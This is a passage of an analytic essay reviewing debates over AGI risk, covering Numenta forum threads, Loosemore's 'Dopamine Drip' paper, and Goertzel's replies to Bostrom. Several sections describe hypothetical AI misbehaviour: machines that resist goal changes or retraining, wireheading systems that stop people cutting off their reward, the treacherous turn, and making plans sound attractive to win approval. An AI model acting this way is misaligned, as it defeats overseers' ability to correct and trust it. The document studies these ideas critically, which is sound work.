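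This confuses two senses of "appreciate". To improve itself, a machine has to recognise which of two designs is more intelligent, but it doesn't have to want the weaker one to survive. Engineers who can tell a good program from a bad one often delete the bad one. Byrne accepted that machines might kill people anyway, but thought the machines could rebuild them from the human genome, which he called a file of numbers. He therefore considered AGI the only one of the great threats to humanity that was reversible. But a genome doesn't record anyone's memories, so machines that wanted to bring people back could at best make new ones.

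A member who signed as vlab accepted Byrne's premise but asked why machines would need everybody. vlab suggested that a tenth of the population, or a tenth of one per cent, might be a large enough sample. The smaller share would have been roughly 7 million of the about 7.3 billion people alive in 2015. vlab called this a small point, but it seriously weakens Byrne's argument, because a machine that needs only some humans has no reason to spare any particular one.

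Ray expected machines to get around whatever ethical rules programmers gave them, so he looked for something deeper than rules. He believed that all sentient beings sense a kind of wholeness, which he identified with love, and that a truly intelligent machine would have this sense built in. He thought it would also see that its best chance of survival was for the whole to survive. He admitted he could not prove any of this. As signs of it, he said that everyone notices unfairness and that people write free software.

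Ray's signs come from a social species whose members depend on one another, so they are weak evidence about a machine with a different origin. His point about survival is stronger, but it holds only while the machine needs people, for instance to run its power stations. Lohbihler replied that he thought the list had agreed that an AGI would not think like a human, and that he did not want to depend on a machine's love. If it wanted company, it could make other machines. A later post on Numenta's web forum reached Ray's conclusion by defining real superintelligence as enlightenment rather than cleverness, which would bring empathy for all living things. Bostrom's machine is not superintelligent under that definition, but it is just as dangerous.

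Ray then argued that machines and people would compete only over scarce things. A machine that could go anywhere and produce unlimited energy, he wrote, would go about its business and occasionally check that people were all right. Lohbihler agreed, except that he still thought machines would be indifferent to people by default and so wouldn't check on them. Ray replied that Lohbihler was probably right.

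Lohbihler conceded more than he had to, because later abundance would not protect people in the meantime. A machine would start on Earth and build whatever took it elsewhere from materials and energy that people also use. But in a single day Ray had tried two separate arguments, faced objections to both and given up part of the second, which an essay would seldom show.

### Is a cortex enough?

John Blackburn reopened the thread in June to dispute Ray's claim on Facebook that HTM performs with true intelligence. Blackburn had tried HTM on measurements from a bridge, and an older kind of neural network had modelled them much better. He also doubted that most of the brain was just scaffolding for the neocortex, because he had heard that birds have no neocortex, yet some make tools.

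Matt Taylor, who looked after Numenta's open-source community, replied that if the neocortex has true intelligence, people might say that software working on the same basic principles has it too. He found it encouraging that HTM performed about as well as some other methods. By Taylor's definition, a system can be truly intelligent and still forecast badly. That definition may suit a research programme, but the risk from a machine depends on what it can do.

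The members then discussed the parts of the brain outside the cortex, which matter more for Hawkins's reassurance. Dillon Bender said Hawkins often talked about the need for them. Lohbihler disagreed, saying he had never seen Numenta research any structure other than the cortex or plan to develop one. Taylor said the company did need such parts, including the encoders that turn data into something like nerve signals, but did not care much about making them biologically accurate. Lohbihler accepted that as a fair summary.

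If Numenta replaced some of the older structures with its own software, the safety of the result would depend on what engineers put there. Julian Samaroo, who knew mainstream machine learning better than HTM, had already suggested connecting HTM layers to a reinforcement-learning layer, which would learn from rewards and punishments what to do. He thought the cortex and the basal ganglia probably worked together in much the same way. One of the algorithms he recommended, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each possible action, and a trained system normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

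A machine that joined a rich model of the world to such a layer would look much more like Bostrom's utility maximiser than like Hawkins's map. Samaroo was only giving practical advice on how to get behaviour out of HTM, and the simple layer he had in mind posed no danger. But the obvious way to make the software act was to add a source of motivation, which Hawkins was counting on engineers to leave out.

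Byrne defended the study of the cortex the same day. He also thought Numenta might be making a mistake by ignoring deep-learning researchers, who had a lot to teach it.

### Later arguments on Numenta's forum

In 2018 a forum member opened the thread *Tradeoff between generality and optimallity in regards to AI alignment issues* with a possible answer to Bostrom's argument. (Alignment means making a machine's goals match what people want.) Conventional machine learning optimises one objective as far as it can, while HTM only tries to predict sequences fairly well. If a system has to give up some performance on each task to handle many, a truly general machine might never optimise an objective far enough to find the strange solutions Bostrom feared.

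But a strange solution doesn't have to be perfect to beat an ordinary one. If Bostrom's smile-making machine got only half of what its electrodes could achieve, it would still produce 12 hours of smiling a day, far more than jokes would. The member was not sure of the idea either, and wrote later in *Tradeoff between generality and optimallity* that "my default position is to worry".

Some members sounded more like Hawkins. One wrote that "the cortex just thinks", since its neurons adjust their connections to represent patterns better and nothing in that process aims at making paper clips. This member would rather read a machine's thoughts than let it act. Another argued that people have countless conflicting goals, which stop them from taking any single goal to an extreme, and asked why machines should be different. The member who had opened the thread answered that a superintelligent machine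 would reconcile its goals into one consistent ranking, and that its owners would keep giving it resources because it was valuable to them. The first answer depends on Omohundro's argument about consistency, which Bostrom had already weakened. The second assumes only that owners behave as businesses usually do, and it also explains why few owners would be content just to read a machine's thoughts.

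Someone else in the thread calculated how much faster machines could learn by pooling their experience. If 1,000 machines pool what they learn, one day gives them 1,000 days of experience, or about 2.7 years (the post has 3.5), and a week gives them about 19 years. Unlike faster hardware, pooling also shortens the part of learning that has to wait for the physical world. It works only when the experiences don't depend on one another, as when each machine watches a different street, so 1,000 machines couldn't finish a ten-year medical trial in four days.

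In August 2020 Paul_Lamb (2020), in *Numenta Research Meeting*, moved part of the discussion of Hawkins's comments on Stuart Russell to a thread called *AGI and Wireheading*. One member thought a machine that could edit itself would very probably wirehead, meaning stimulate its own reward system directly, and might end up blissful and harmless. Byrnes, a physicist by training, said he had no idea how likely this was. In his account, the basal ganglia memorise which patterns of thought have led to reward. A young machine with easy access to its own reward would therefore become addicted after one try, but a mature one that had never tried it might refuse, as a parent would refuse a drug that meant neglecting the children. Even a wireheading machine could be dangerous if it could still think clearly, because it would have a reason to stop people from cutting off its reward.

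Byrnes expanded his views in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series that forum members discussed in 2022. According to a summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he considers instrumental convergence likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning agents that care about outcomes. Designing reward functions is now one of his research priorities, and Samaroo's 2015 proposal would have needed a reward function.

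Criticism of Hawkins became more personal after *A Thousand Brains* came out. A member opened *Ethics of AI Research* by contrasting Hawkins's idea of amoral intelligence with a principle of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Later in the discussion, a member wrote of "trying to call out Jeff" on the point. Others thought the subject was premature, and one compared it to the ethics of inter-dimensional travel. In 2020, Byrnes had answered a similar complaint by saying that people who think ahead will make mistakes, but they only have to make better decisions than people who don't.

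In the 2021 thread *Politics in AI Research*, one member narrowed Hawkins's position to something easier to defend. This member wrote that AI does not have to be an agent, but that the fear of a paper-clip maker is "a valid concern, if the AI is superintelligent and has goals". Another member argued against going slow because rival countries would not. If that is true, it explains why people will build such machines, but it also gives them less time to make the machines safe.

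Hawkins also had supporters. Under Numenta's announcement of his 2017 article, one reader called it inspiring and agreed that machine intelligence would solve many of humanity's problems.

It is impossible to tell from these threads how many users took each side. Ray and Lohbihler wrote 11 of the 14 messages in the main chain from May 2015. The 2018 thread drew 61 replies and 2,508 views, so most visits produced no reply. The subject also attracts people who like to argue about it. A member remarked in *Ethics of AI Research* that ethics drew far more traffic than the technology did. Other people may never have joined. In *AI Safety and Value Alignment*, a newcomer who had wanted to study neuroscience to work on HTM said they had become apprehensive after remembering Yudkowsky's writings, and noted how little forum members discussed the matter. The reply was that the work would continue regardless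 and needed people who understood the wider issues.

### The AGI list in 2025

In August 2025 Matt Mahoney summarised a LessWrong discussion of existential risk for the AGI list, whose members include builders of cognitive architectures. He agreed that nobody knows how to give an AGI the right goals. His reason was a result he called Wolpert's law, that two agents cannot each predict the other. He concluded that people could not predict an agent smarter than themselves, and so could not control it. The step from prediction to control is doubtful. A passenger cannot predict every turn of a taxi driver who knows the city better, but can still expect to reach the station because the driver intends to go there. That expectation depends on knowing the driver's goal, however, and Mahoney had already agreed that nobody can guarantee a machine's goals.

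Mahoney also wrote that a large language model, a network that predicts text, has no goals, but the applications that use it do. This distinction would have helped the NuPIC members ten years earlier, because Hawkins could be right that an artificial neocortex has no goals even if the robot that contains it does. Mahoney thought alignment looked solvable for now, since users can tell a language model to express any human goal. Expressing a goal is easier than reliably pursuing it, though. Even with alignment solved, he expected machines to replace friends and lovers as well as workers, until people stopped having children. He thought people would build AGI anyway, because human labour costs $50 trillion a year.

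Dorian Aur answered that his own approach avoided these problems altogether. He wanted to build intelligence from physical charges and fields, like those in and around neurons, and he compared digital AI to a flight simulator that never leaves the ground. His machines would grow and adapt in the world as people do. But people's goals often conflict even though they grow up in the world, so building a machine from different material would not determine its goals. Like Hawkins, Aur used his theory of intelligence to argue that the danger did not apply to the machines he hoped to build.

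## Richard Loosemore's paper: would a very intelligent machine notice its own mistake?

Richard Loosemore, who designed AGI systems and worked at Wells College in New York State, made the fullest connectionist case against the risk scenarios. He presented it in March 2014 at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, four months before Bostrom's book appeared. He was answering Omohundro and two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Loosemore accepted that machines could become extremely powerful, and in 2012 he and Ben Goertzel had written a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

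Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a different step, the claim that an unstoppable machine might ruin people's lives while trying to make them happy. The nanny in his title comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he did not see why a machine that proposed it should count as superintelligent.

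### The network trained on smiling faces

Loosemore built on a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard over machines that learn to value happiness from people's faces. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who train a neural network to tell smiling people from frowning ones and then build the network into a machine's motives. The machine behaves well while it is weak. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it finds that tiny smiley faces also satisfy the network, and it fills the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that the example contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could tell a smiley from a human face.

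When the two men argued by email in June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two pictures apart. Any program can do that, because their pixels differ. Sorting them into good and bad is harder, because neither picture carries a label. He gave the example of an army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead.

He also made up a small data set. The programmers show the machine three smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen pictures. The machine later gets eighteen new pictures, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. The two rules give different answers for the smileys, and more computing power would not help, because nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the programmers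 had in mind.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that people agree well enough about such things to understand one another. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for classifications that agreed with theirs. But that condition is itself a goal, and somebody has to specify what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky had asked in the same exchange whether tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would count. By then Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of emotions and preferred a machine that kept learning it from people. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, and he doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly for ever.

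Loosemore sided with Hibbard and responded to a later argument by Yudkowsky. In 2011 Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks whether the machine's goals match what the programmers intended. He liked the idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking them.

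The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. If their satisfaction is a score to maximise, rewiring raises the score, and the machine has no reason to ask first. Yudkowsky had illustrated this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story about a device that brings about whichever future scores best. Users who regret their wish can press a button, but any future in which they press it scores very low. As a user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them, which keeps the button unpressed and the score high.

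If the programmers instead have to approve every plan, they will refuse a plan to rewire them. Yudkowsky's example does not apply to that design, so Loosemore's question was fair. However, the programmers can stop only the plans that the machine submits and that they understand, and a machine that wants approval has a reason to make its plans sound attractive.

### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore thought that people believed in the nanny because they had one kind of machine in mind, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Its basic elements are symbols that each stand for an identifiable thing in the world. Rules join the symbols into statements, attach a degree of truth to each statement and derive new statements from old ones. The symbols have no inner workings that could make combinations of them behave unpredictably. The machine's goals are also statements, which planning software breaks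 into smaller goals, and the machine chooses its actions by maximising utility.

He called his alternative Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its elements may mean nothing individually, and each has active machinery inside it. They keep changing their states to satisfy a very large number of weak constraints, any of which can be overridden by others. People read a smudged word this way, seeing the word that best fits the surviving ink, the neighbouring letters and the sense of the sentence, taken together.

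Loosemore took the idea from the neural networks that James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. In a simple network of this kind, unit *i* has an activity *aᵢ*, and the constraint between units *i* and *j* has a strength *wᵢⱼ*, which is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The overall fit is the sum of *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ* over all pairs. Units switch on or off whenever that improves the fit, and the network settles when no single switch would improve it.

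In a swarm design, the machine's motives settle in the same way as its thoughts, so no single line of code determines them. Loosemore argued that this design also had the better record, since nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion swarm intelligences already existed in the form of people. If brains do work that way, people are evidence that a swarm design can be intelligent, but they are poor evidence that it is safe, since some people keep harming others even though they understand that their victims object. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an expanded version of the paper that he posted on LessWrong in 2015, Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had built a complete swarm AGI either.

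### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

The paper's main argument is about the logical design. Loosemore claimed that the nanny story works only if the machine treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argued against it.

1. The nanny concludes that a dopamine drip is the best way to make people happy.
2. It is highly intelligent, so it knows that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information may overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be wrong. Engineers may have introduced faults when they updated its reasoning software. It also has limited time, so it has to cut some searches short.
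3. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they intended and that a design error has produced the plan.
4. The nanny goes ahead anyway, which means that it behaves as if its conclusion could not be wrong.
5. It therefore knows that it is fallible and is built to act as if it were not. No coherent mind could tolerate such a contradiction, least of all a superintelligent one.

In the 2015 version, Loosemore added an argument about the machine's history. A nanny that ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip would probably have made similar blunders throughout its development, and he asked how it could ever have become superintelligent.

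Loosemore cited a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm as evidence that his opponents accepted the Doctrine. They compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. He read this literalness as a clear statement of the Doctrine. But Muehlhauser and Helm were describing how the genie handles its instructions, and a genie could follow a rule to the letter while accepting that any of its factual beliefs might be wrong.

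### The nanny under each design

The difference between the designs is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a logical nanny scores the average pleasure of the population from 0 to 10. Medicine, company and interesting work would reliably produce a 6. The drip would produce a 10 if it worked and a 0 if people prevented it, and the nanny estimates that the drip has a 90 per cent chance of working. The drip's expected score is therefore 9, so the nanny chooses it.

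Then people protest. The nanny believes them and expects more resistance, so it lowers the chance of success to 70 per cent. The drip now scores 7 and still wins. The protests would change the decision only if they pushed the chance below 60 per cent. The nanny also believes the programmers when they say they meant something else, but the score doesn't include what they meant, so the nanny can choose the drip without thinking itself infallible.

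In a swarm nanny, "put everyone on a drip" is a proposal that other parts of the network support or oppose. Suppose one strong constraint adds 5 in its favour, because the drip would cause pleasure, and 40 weak ones subtract 0.5 each. The weak ones include the facts that people refuse the drip, that they would lose their friendships, and that doctors are supposed to ask for consent. The total is 5 − 20 = −15, so the network rejects the proposal. If ten of the weak constraints were missing, the total would still be −10. At least 31 of the 40 would have to be missing for the total to be positive.

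Loosemore relied on this feature when readers suggested ways a swarm might go wrong. A disaster, he said, would require a huge number of constraints to fail independently at once. If each of the 40 had a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own, the chance that 31 failed together would be far below one in a billion billion.

But the constraints could fail together. If the machine learned all 40 from records of people complaining, a plan that stops people from complaining would remove every objection at once, and a dopamine drip probably would stop the complaints. The constraints protect people only if they concern what people want before the drip goes in, and only if they affect which plans the machine chooses. A network could use people's refusal of the drip to predict what they will do next without counting it against the drip. Loosemore's swarm is safe in this example because its designer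 made its information about people affect its choice of plans.

### Knowing and caring

The main reply in the LessWrong discussion was that nobody believed in the Doctrine. One reader posted a comment titled *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, after one of Loosemore's headings. The reader agreed that the Doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky held it. Yudkowsky expected the machine to hear the protests and update its beliefs, but he didn't expect the protests to change what it did. Another reader thought "goal infallibility" would be a better name. A machine can doubt everything it believes and still have no reason to doubt its goal, because a goal is not a claim that evidence could refute.

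One reader of Loosemore's 2015 post gave the example of a machine programmed to maximise a quantity called B001, which then discovers that its makers would have preferred B002. The reader asked why the machine would switch, since switching would produce less B001.

Rob Bensinger had summed up this reply in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care", in answer to an earlier essay by Loosemore. He also argued that programmers have to write the first version of a machine's goals while it is still too simple to understand an instruction such as "be friendly". By the time it understands what they meant, it already has motives, and it will use its new understanding to pursue those motives. Bensinger accepted that a machine would be safe if its original code made it care about its programmers' true intentions, but he thought that writing such code was most of the problem.

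People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Natural selection shaped human desires through their effects on reproduction, but people who learn this still use contraception, and they aren't making a logical error. The comparison is imperfect because Loosemore's engineers, unlike evolution, would have intentions and would tell the machine to check with them.

The argument about timing has held up less well than the slogan. Developers now train language models on a vast amount of human writing before training them to behave in particular ways. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a recent essay, notes that such models therefore need to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, but grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

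### Loosemore's answers

Loosemore said that his critics had missed the point. He wrote that he had made up the name "the Doctrine" for behaviour they themselves predicted, in which a machine sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that this reading is wrong. He also said that Omohundro had agreed at the 2014 symposium that the Doctrine was implicit in the machines they were discussing.

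This defence changes the Doctrine. In the paper, the machine cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, which does clash with what it knows about itself. In the discussion, Loosemore described a machine that sees the mistake but is hardwired to carry on. A reader pointed out the difference, and Loosemore thought it insubstantial. But the difference decides whether his argument works, because the second machine has no contradiction to discover. "My makers regret giving me this goal" and "I am going to pursue this goal" can both be true.

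He could still appeal to the vagueness of abstract concepts. If the programmers store the goal as the word "happiness", the machine has to work out what the word covers. People who say that life on a drip is not happiness are giving it evidence about its own goal, and it would be reasoning badly if it ignored them. If the programmers store the goal as a formula for a certain state of brain chemistry, the machine has nothing to interpret, and what people say about happiness is irrelevant. Loosemore's argument applies to the first machine and his critics' argument to the second. A machine trained on examples, like Yudkowsky's network of smiles, could be either kind, and its programmers might not know which.

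His argument about the machine's history has a similar limit. If the nanny gets a dose wrong, the patient dies and its score falls, so it has a reason to correct its factual beliefs. Its score doesn't fall when it disregards what its makers meant, so it can become very good at medicine, persuasion and engineering without getting any better at respecting their wishes. During development, the programmers can correct this by retraining a machine that ignores them. That is a real protection, but a machine that plans ahead might behave well only until they can no longer retrain it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

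Loosemore also complained that his opponents kept assuming careless engineers. He argued that their scenarios were supposed to involve builders who had done their best, so any easy fix should already be in place. He was right to hold them to that, though his critics doubted that the fix was easy. He also said that people who built real systems would never use a utility function with a stack of goals. He counted Goertzel among the builders who accepted the paper's logic, although Goertzel's own published objection to Bostrom concerned whether his scenarios were likely, not whether they were coherent.

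The dispute therefore rests on one premise, that a highly intelligent machine will be guided by its knowledge of what people want. Loosemore treated this as part of being intelligent. He rejected technical definitions that count a pure optimiser as intelligent, and wanted to start from the way people think. But a machine that predicts and plans very well without being guided by what its makers meant would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. His critics were right that such a machine is possible in principle, and he did not show that the idea is contradictory.

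Loosemore also believed that nobody will ever get a machine of that kind to work, which is a better argument. He wrote in 2015 that logical designs would always be less intelligent than people, and the spread of neural networks has supported part of that engineering prediction. But the premise still fails, because deep-learning researchers usually train their networks to raise or lower one explicit number. A network can have the distributed internal structure that Loosemore wanted and still learn its behaviour from a badly chosen score.

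### Would the machine repair itself?

Loosemore ended by predicting that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its design and turn itself into a swarm, with the checking code in the most secure place it could find. He thought this would make even the worst-designed machine safe.

A machine would have good reason to fix faults in its reasoning, because they stop it from reaching its goals. The logical nanny would therefore adopt a swarm's way of recognising faces or understanding speech. But it would have reason to refuse a swarm's motives. It currently scores the drip at 7 and ordinary care at 6, so it would see a redesign that made it give up the drip as a loss. Byrnes's coffee-fetching robot avoided hearing a new order for the same reason.

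In 2015 Loosemore described a more plausible route, in which engineers have the unfinished machine help redesign itself, long before it has access to dopamine. They could ask it to list how its goal differs from what they meant, and it could give a useful answer without caring about the difference. They would have to ask when it was clever enough to see the flaw but still too weak to gain by hiding it.

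## Ben Goertzel's reply to Bostrom: possible is not the same as probable

Richard Loosemore thought the disaster scenarios contradicted themselves. Ben Goertzel, who had written with him about the intelligence explosion, granted that they could happen but asked why anyone considered them likely. Goertzel was also building an AGI and expected to succeed.

Goertzel's project, OpenCog, is an open-source cognitive architecture that combines several methods, including probabilistic reasoning, a way of evolving programs and a mechanism for allocating attention. In 2008 the Singularity Institute, which he later criticised, and his company Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog. He became the institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He had known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's firm Webmind to persuade it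 to slow down or stop, and on the same visit showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to create AGI. Goertzel describes the visit in his 2025 essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He also knew Bostrom, and in 2012 they helped to organise a conference at Oxford on the impacts of AGI.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel described his AGI work on his blog, and many people influenced by the Singularity Institute left comments hoping it would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

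Goertzel said he had never found a careful argument for this claim, so he assembled one from what the institute's supporters had told him.

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them in a machine might soon turn into something that ignores people.
- At some level of intelligence a machine would probably improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff".
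- A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved safe would probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds plausible and doubted the other three. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. (Only humans have held those values, so their history is weak evidence of how robust a machine's copy would be.) He thought a hard takeoff could come only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress until then. His main complaint was that "pointing out that something scary is possible, is a very different thing" from arguing that it is likely.

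Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Such a proof would rest on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He preferred to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their thinking. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard humanity against dangerous technology.

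Bostrom's treacherous turn is a problem for this plan, since a machine that behaves well while it is weak may stop once it is stronger. Goertzel later answered that researchers could look for treacherous turns in machines less intelligent than people and learn what causes them. This would help if the causes are the same in more intelligent machines. But a machine too weak to gain anything by deceiving its makers can't show what a stronger one would do.

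In 2010 Goertzel listed Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, but in 2015 he read Bostrom's book as a more rigorous version of that idea.

### Six tenets

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a long review published in 2015, Goertzel summed up the position he found in Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

1. Known physics very probably allows superintelligence.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
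3. People will usually find it very hard to predict how a self-improving, superhuman machine will develop.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals, and can modify itself freely, will probably stop pursuing them eventually.
5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race, because the machine would care about people no more than builders care about ants under a construction site.

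Goertzel tended to agree with the first four, agreed partly with the fifth and did not accept the sixth. He said this put him very close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, since most people would question even the first. He expected human-level AGI within one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cited, and thought a world-transforming superintelligence would follow in well under 16 years. So he could not argue, as many critics did, that the problem was too remote to matter.

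The fourth tenet describes Bostrom's view poorly, because his instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a machine will try to keep its goals. His main worry was that builders would give it the wrong goals in the first place. Accepting the fourth tenet also created a problem for Goertzel's own position, since he relied on people to teach machines good values, which would protect no one if the machines later discarded them.

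### Which minds will people build?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible "in principle". Goertzel replied that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, a possibility nobody worries about. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent machines are likely to have in the actual universe, and he suspected that some kinds of intelligence suit some goals much better than others.

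The thesis can't settle that question, but it does refute the common reassurance that any sufficiently intelligent machine must also be good, because that only requires a bad one to be possible. The chicken is a poor comparison because physicists can calculate that it will never appear, and nobody can do the same for a superintelligence with a bad goal. Goertzel himself complained that Bostrom's claim about a "broad spectrum" of agents seeking survival and resources could mean 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and that nobody knew enough to say which.

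His better argument was that engineers don't pick minds at random. The first AGIs will come from systems that people design, use and teach, and their successors will inherit some of that history. Even if only one possible mind in a million is friendly, we can infer very little from that about a mind that people have tried to make friendly.

The chance of a friendly mind depends on how strongly human design and teaching favour one. If they multiply the odds by 100,000, the odds rise from about 1 to a million to 1 to 10, only a 9 per cent chance. If they multiply the odds by 100 million, the chance is 99 per cent. Goertzel gave good reasons to expect a large factor, but neither he nor his opponents had measured it. Builders may also favour the wrong things. In his 2025 essay, Goertzel listed a company's profit and a military's success among the narrow goals that worried him.

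By then, the argument made by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no longer depended on random minds. A reader commenting on Goertzel's essay pointed out that their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes its prediction about machines built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Because that claim is about how the machines are built, it is harder to answer by saying that builders make choices. Goertzel is also critical of current methods, and says his own system is safer partly because it differs from them.

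### Would a machine protect itself?

Goertzel thought Bostrom and Omohundro had projected human motives onto machines. He compared them to a dog that expects all future super-dogs to care about sex, meat and running around in fields. But Bostrom had derived self-preservation from planning, not from human nature. The dog would also be partly right, since people are far more intelligent than dogs and still need food.

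He also argued that a machine attached to its own identity might lose to one that is not. Suppose system A may build any successor it can imagine, while system B may build only successors that continue its identity or keep its goals. A chooses from a larger set of designs, so its best successor should be at least as powerful as B's. After many rounds, the most powerful machines might be ones whose ancestors never cared about surviving or preserving a utility function.

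The restriction would put B at little disadvantage, though, if many powerful designs could serve its goal equally well. A victory for A would also be bad for people. If each generation selects its successors only for power, nothing preserves the values that people taught the first one, and the winners still need materials and energy. Goertzel asked why a universe of such minds should be hostile to humans, and this competition for resources is one answer. He did not consider a simple contest between AGIs very likely, but he thought Omohundro's case for self-preservation depended too heavily on such a contest.

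### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel thought that perverse instantiation was a fault of machines that maximise an explicit reward, and that Bostrom had mistaken it for a fault of AI in general. In his view, a machine that absorbed complicated values by living among people would have no short instruction to misread, though he granted that it could still learn the wrong lessons. He also admitted that OpenCog has formal goals and is "far more goal-driven than any human being", but he expected other processes in the system to influence its behaviour and help rewrite those goals.

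Goertzel turned for an alternative to David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) starts from a standard definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, an agent receives observations, acts, and tries to obtain as much reward as it can. The boundary between agent and environment, and which outcomes count as rewarding, have already been decided.

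Weinbaum and Veitas objected that this leaves out the most general part of intelligence. Giving an agent a goal already gives it a problem, and they thought general intelligence began earlier, with the formation of problems. A designer could not avoid this objection by specifying a universal goal that included every possible goal, because whatever served some of them would defeat others. They also considered agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and develop those goals through the encounter, which the standard definition does not account for.

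Their alternative treats intelligence as a process in which many different interacting parts become better coordinated and form new, distinct wholes. They called the formation of such a whole individuation. Examples include the evolution of life, the growth of a brain and the organisation of a beehive. Goertzel compared the process to childhood, in which children get better at reaching their goals but also become interested in fundamentally different things. A machine that must keep maximising its original goal can't develop in that way.

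Weinbaum told Goertzel at a 2015 conference in Berlin that he considered orthogonality "a deeply flawed understanding of the nature of intelligence". He believed that competence and goals develop together and shape each other. He agreed that a machine with rigid, externally imposed goals would be very dangerous, but he blamed a narrow science of intelligence for that danger. Bostrom's warning therefore still applies to any company that builds such a machine. Veitas later tried to turn the philosophy into a computational model in *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019).

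In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel argued that an open-ended intelligence has two basic aims, to maintain itself as an individual and to grow into something beyond what it currently is. It would never cover the universe with paper clips, because that would destroy it. He did not say that a paper-clip maximiser was impossible, but he would class it as "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" rather than as a general intelligence. Such a process could still kill people without being intelligent, as an atom bomb can.

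The theory is also hard to reconcile with his earlier criticism of Omohundro. In 2015 Goertzel suspected that self-preservation was a human projection. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he describes individuation as essentially survival under uncertain conditions with limited resources. A machine with that aim has a reason to protect itself and secure what it needs, whatever its other goals. He adds that people generally won't be able to foresee which goals such a system will pursue after it transforms itself. If so, confident predictions of doom are unjustified, and so is confidence that the machine will treat people well.

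### How likely does a disaster have to be?

Even if Goertzel was right about all this, an unlikely disaster might still deserve a great deal of work. Goertzel anticipated this answer in his review, writing that Bostrom might argue that the stakes are so high that a fairly small chance of a bad outcome would justify extreme measures.

One can accept everything Goertzel said about likelihood and still want many more people to study the problem. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety even though he was less worried than its founder and unsure how worried he should be.

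Goertzel did not oppose such work, and in 2010 he called AGI ethics "a Very Important Problem". He objected to delay because, if advanced AGI would cure diseases, people would die waiting for it. He suggested that his opponents were "killing my grandma".

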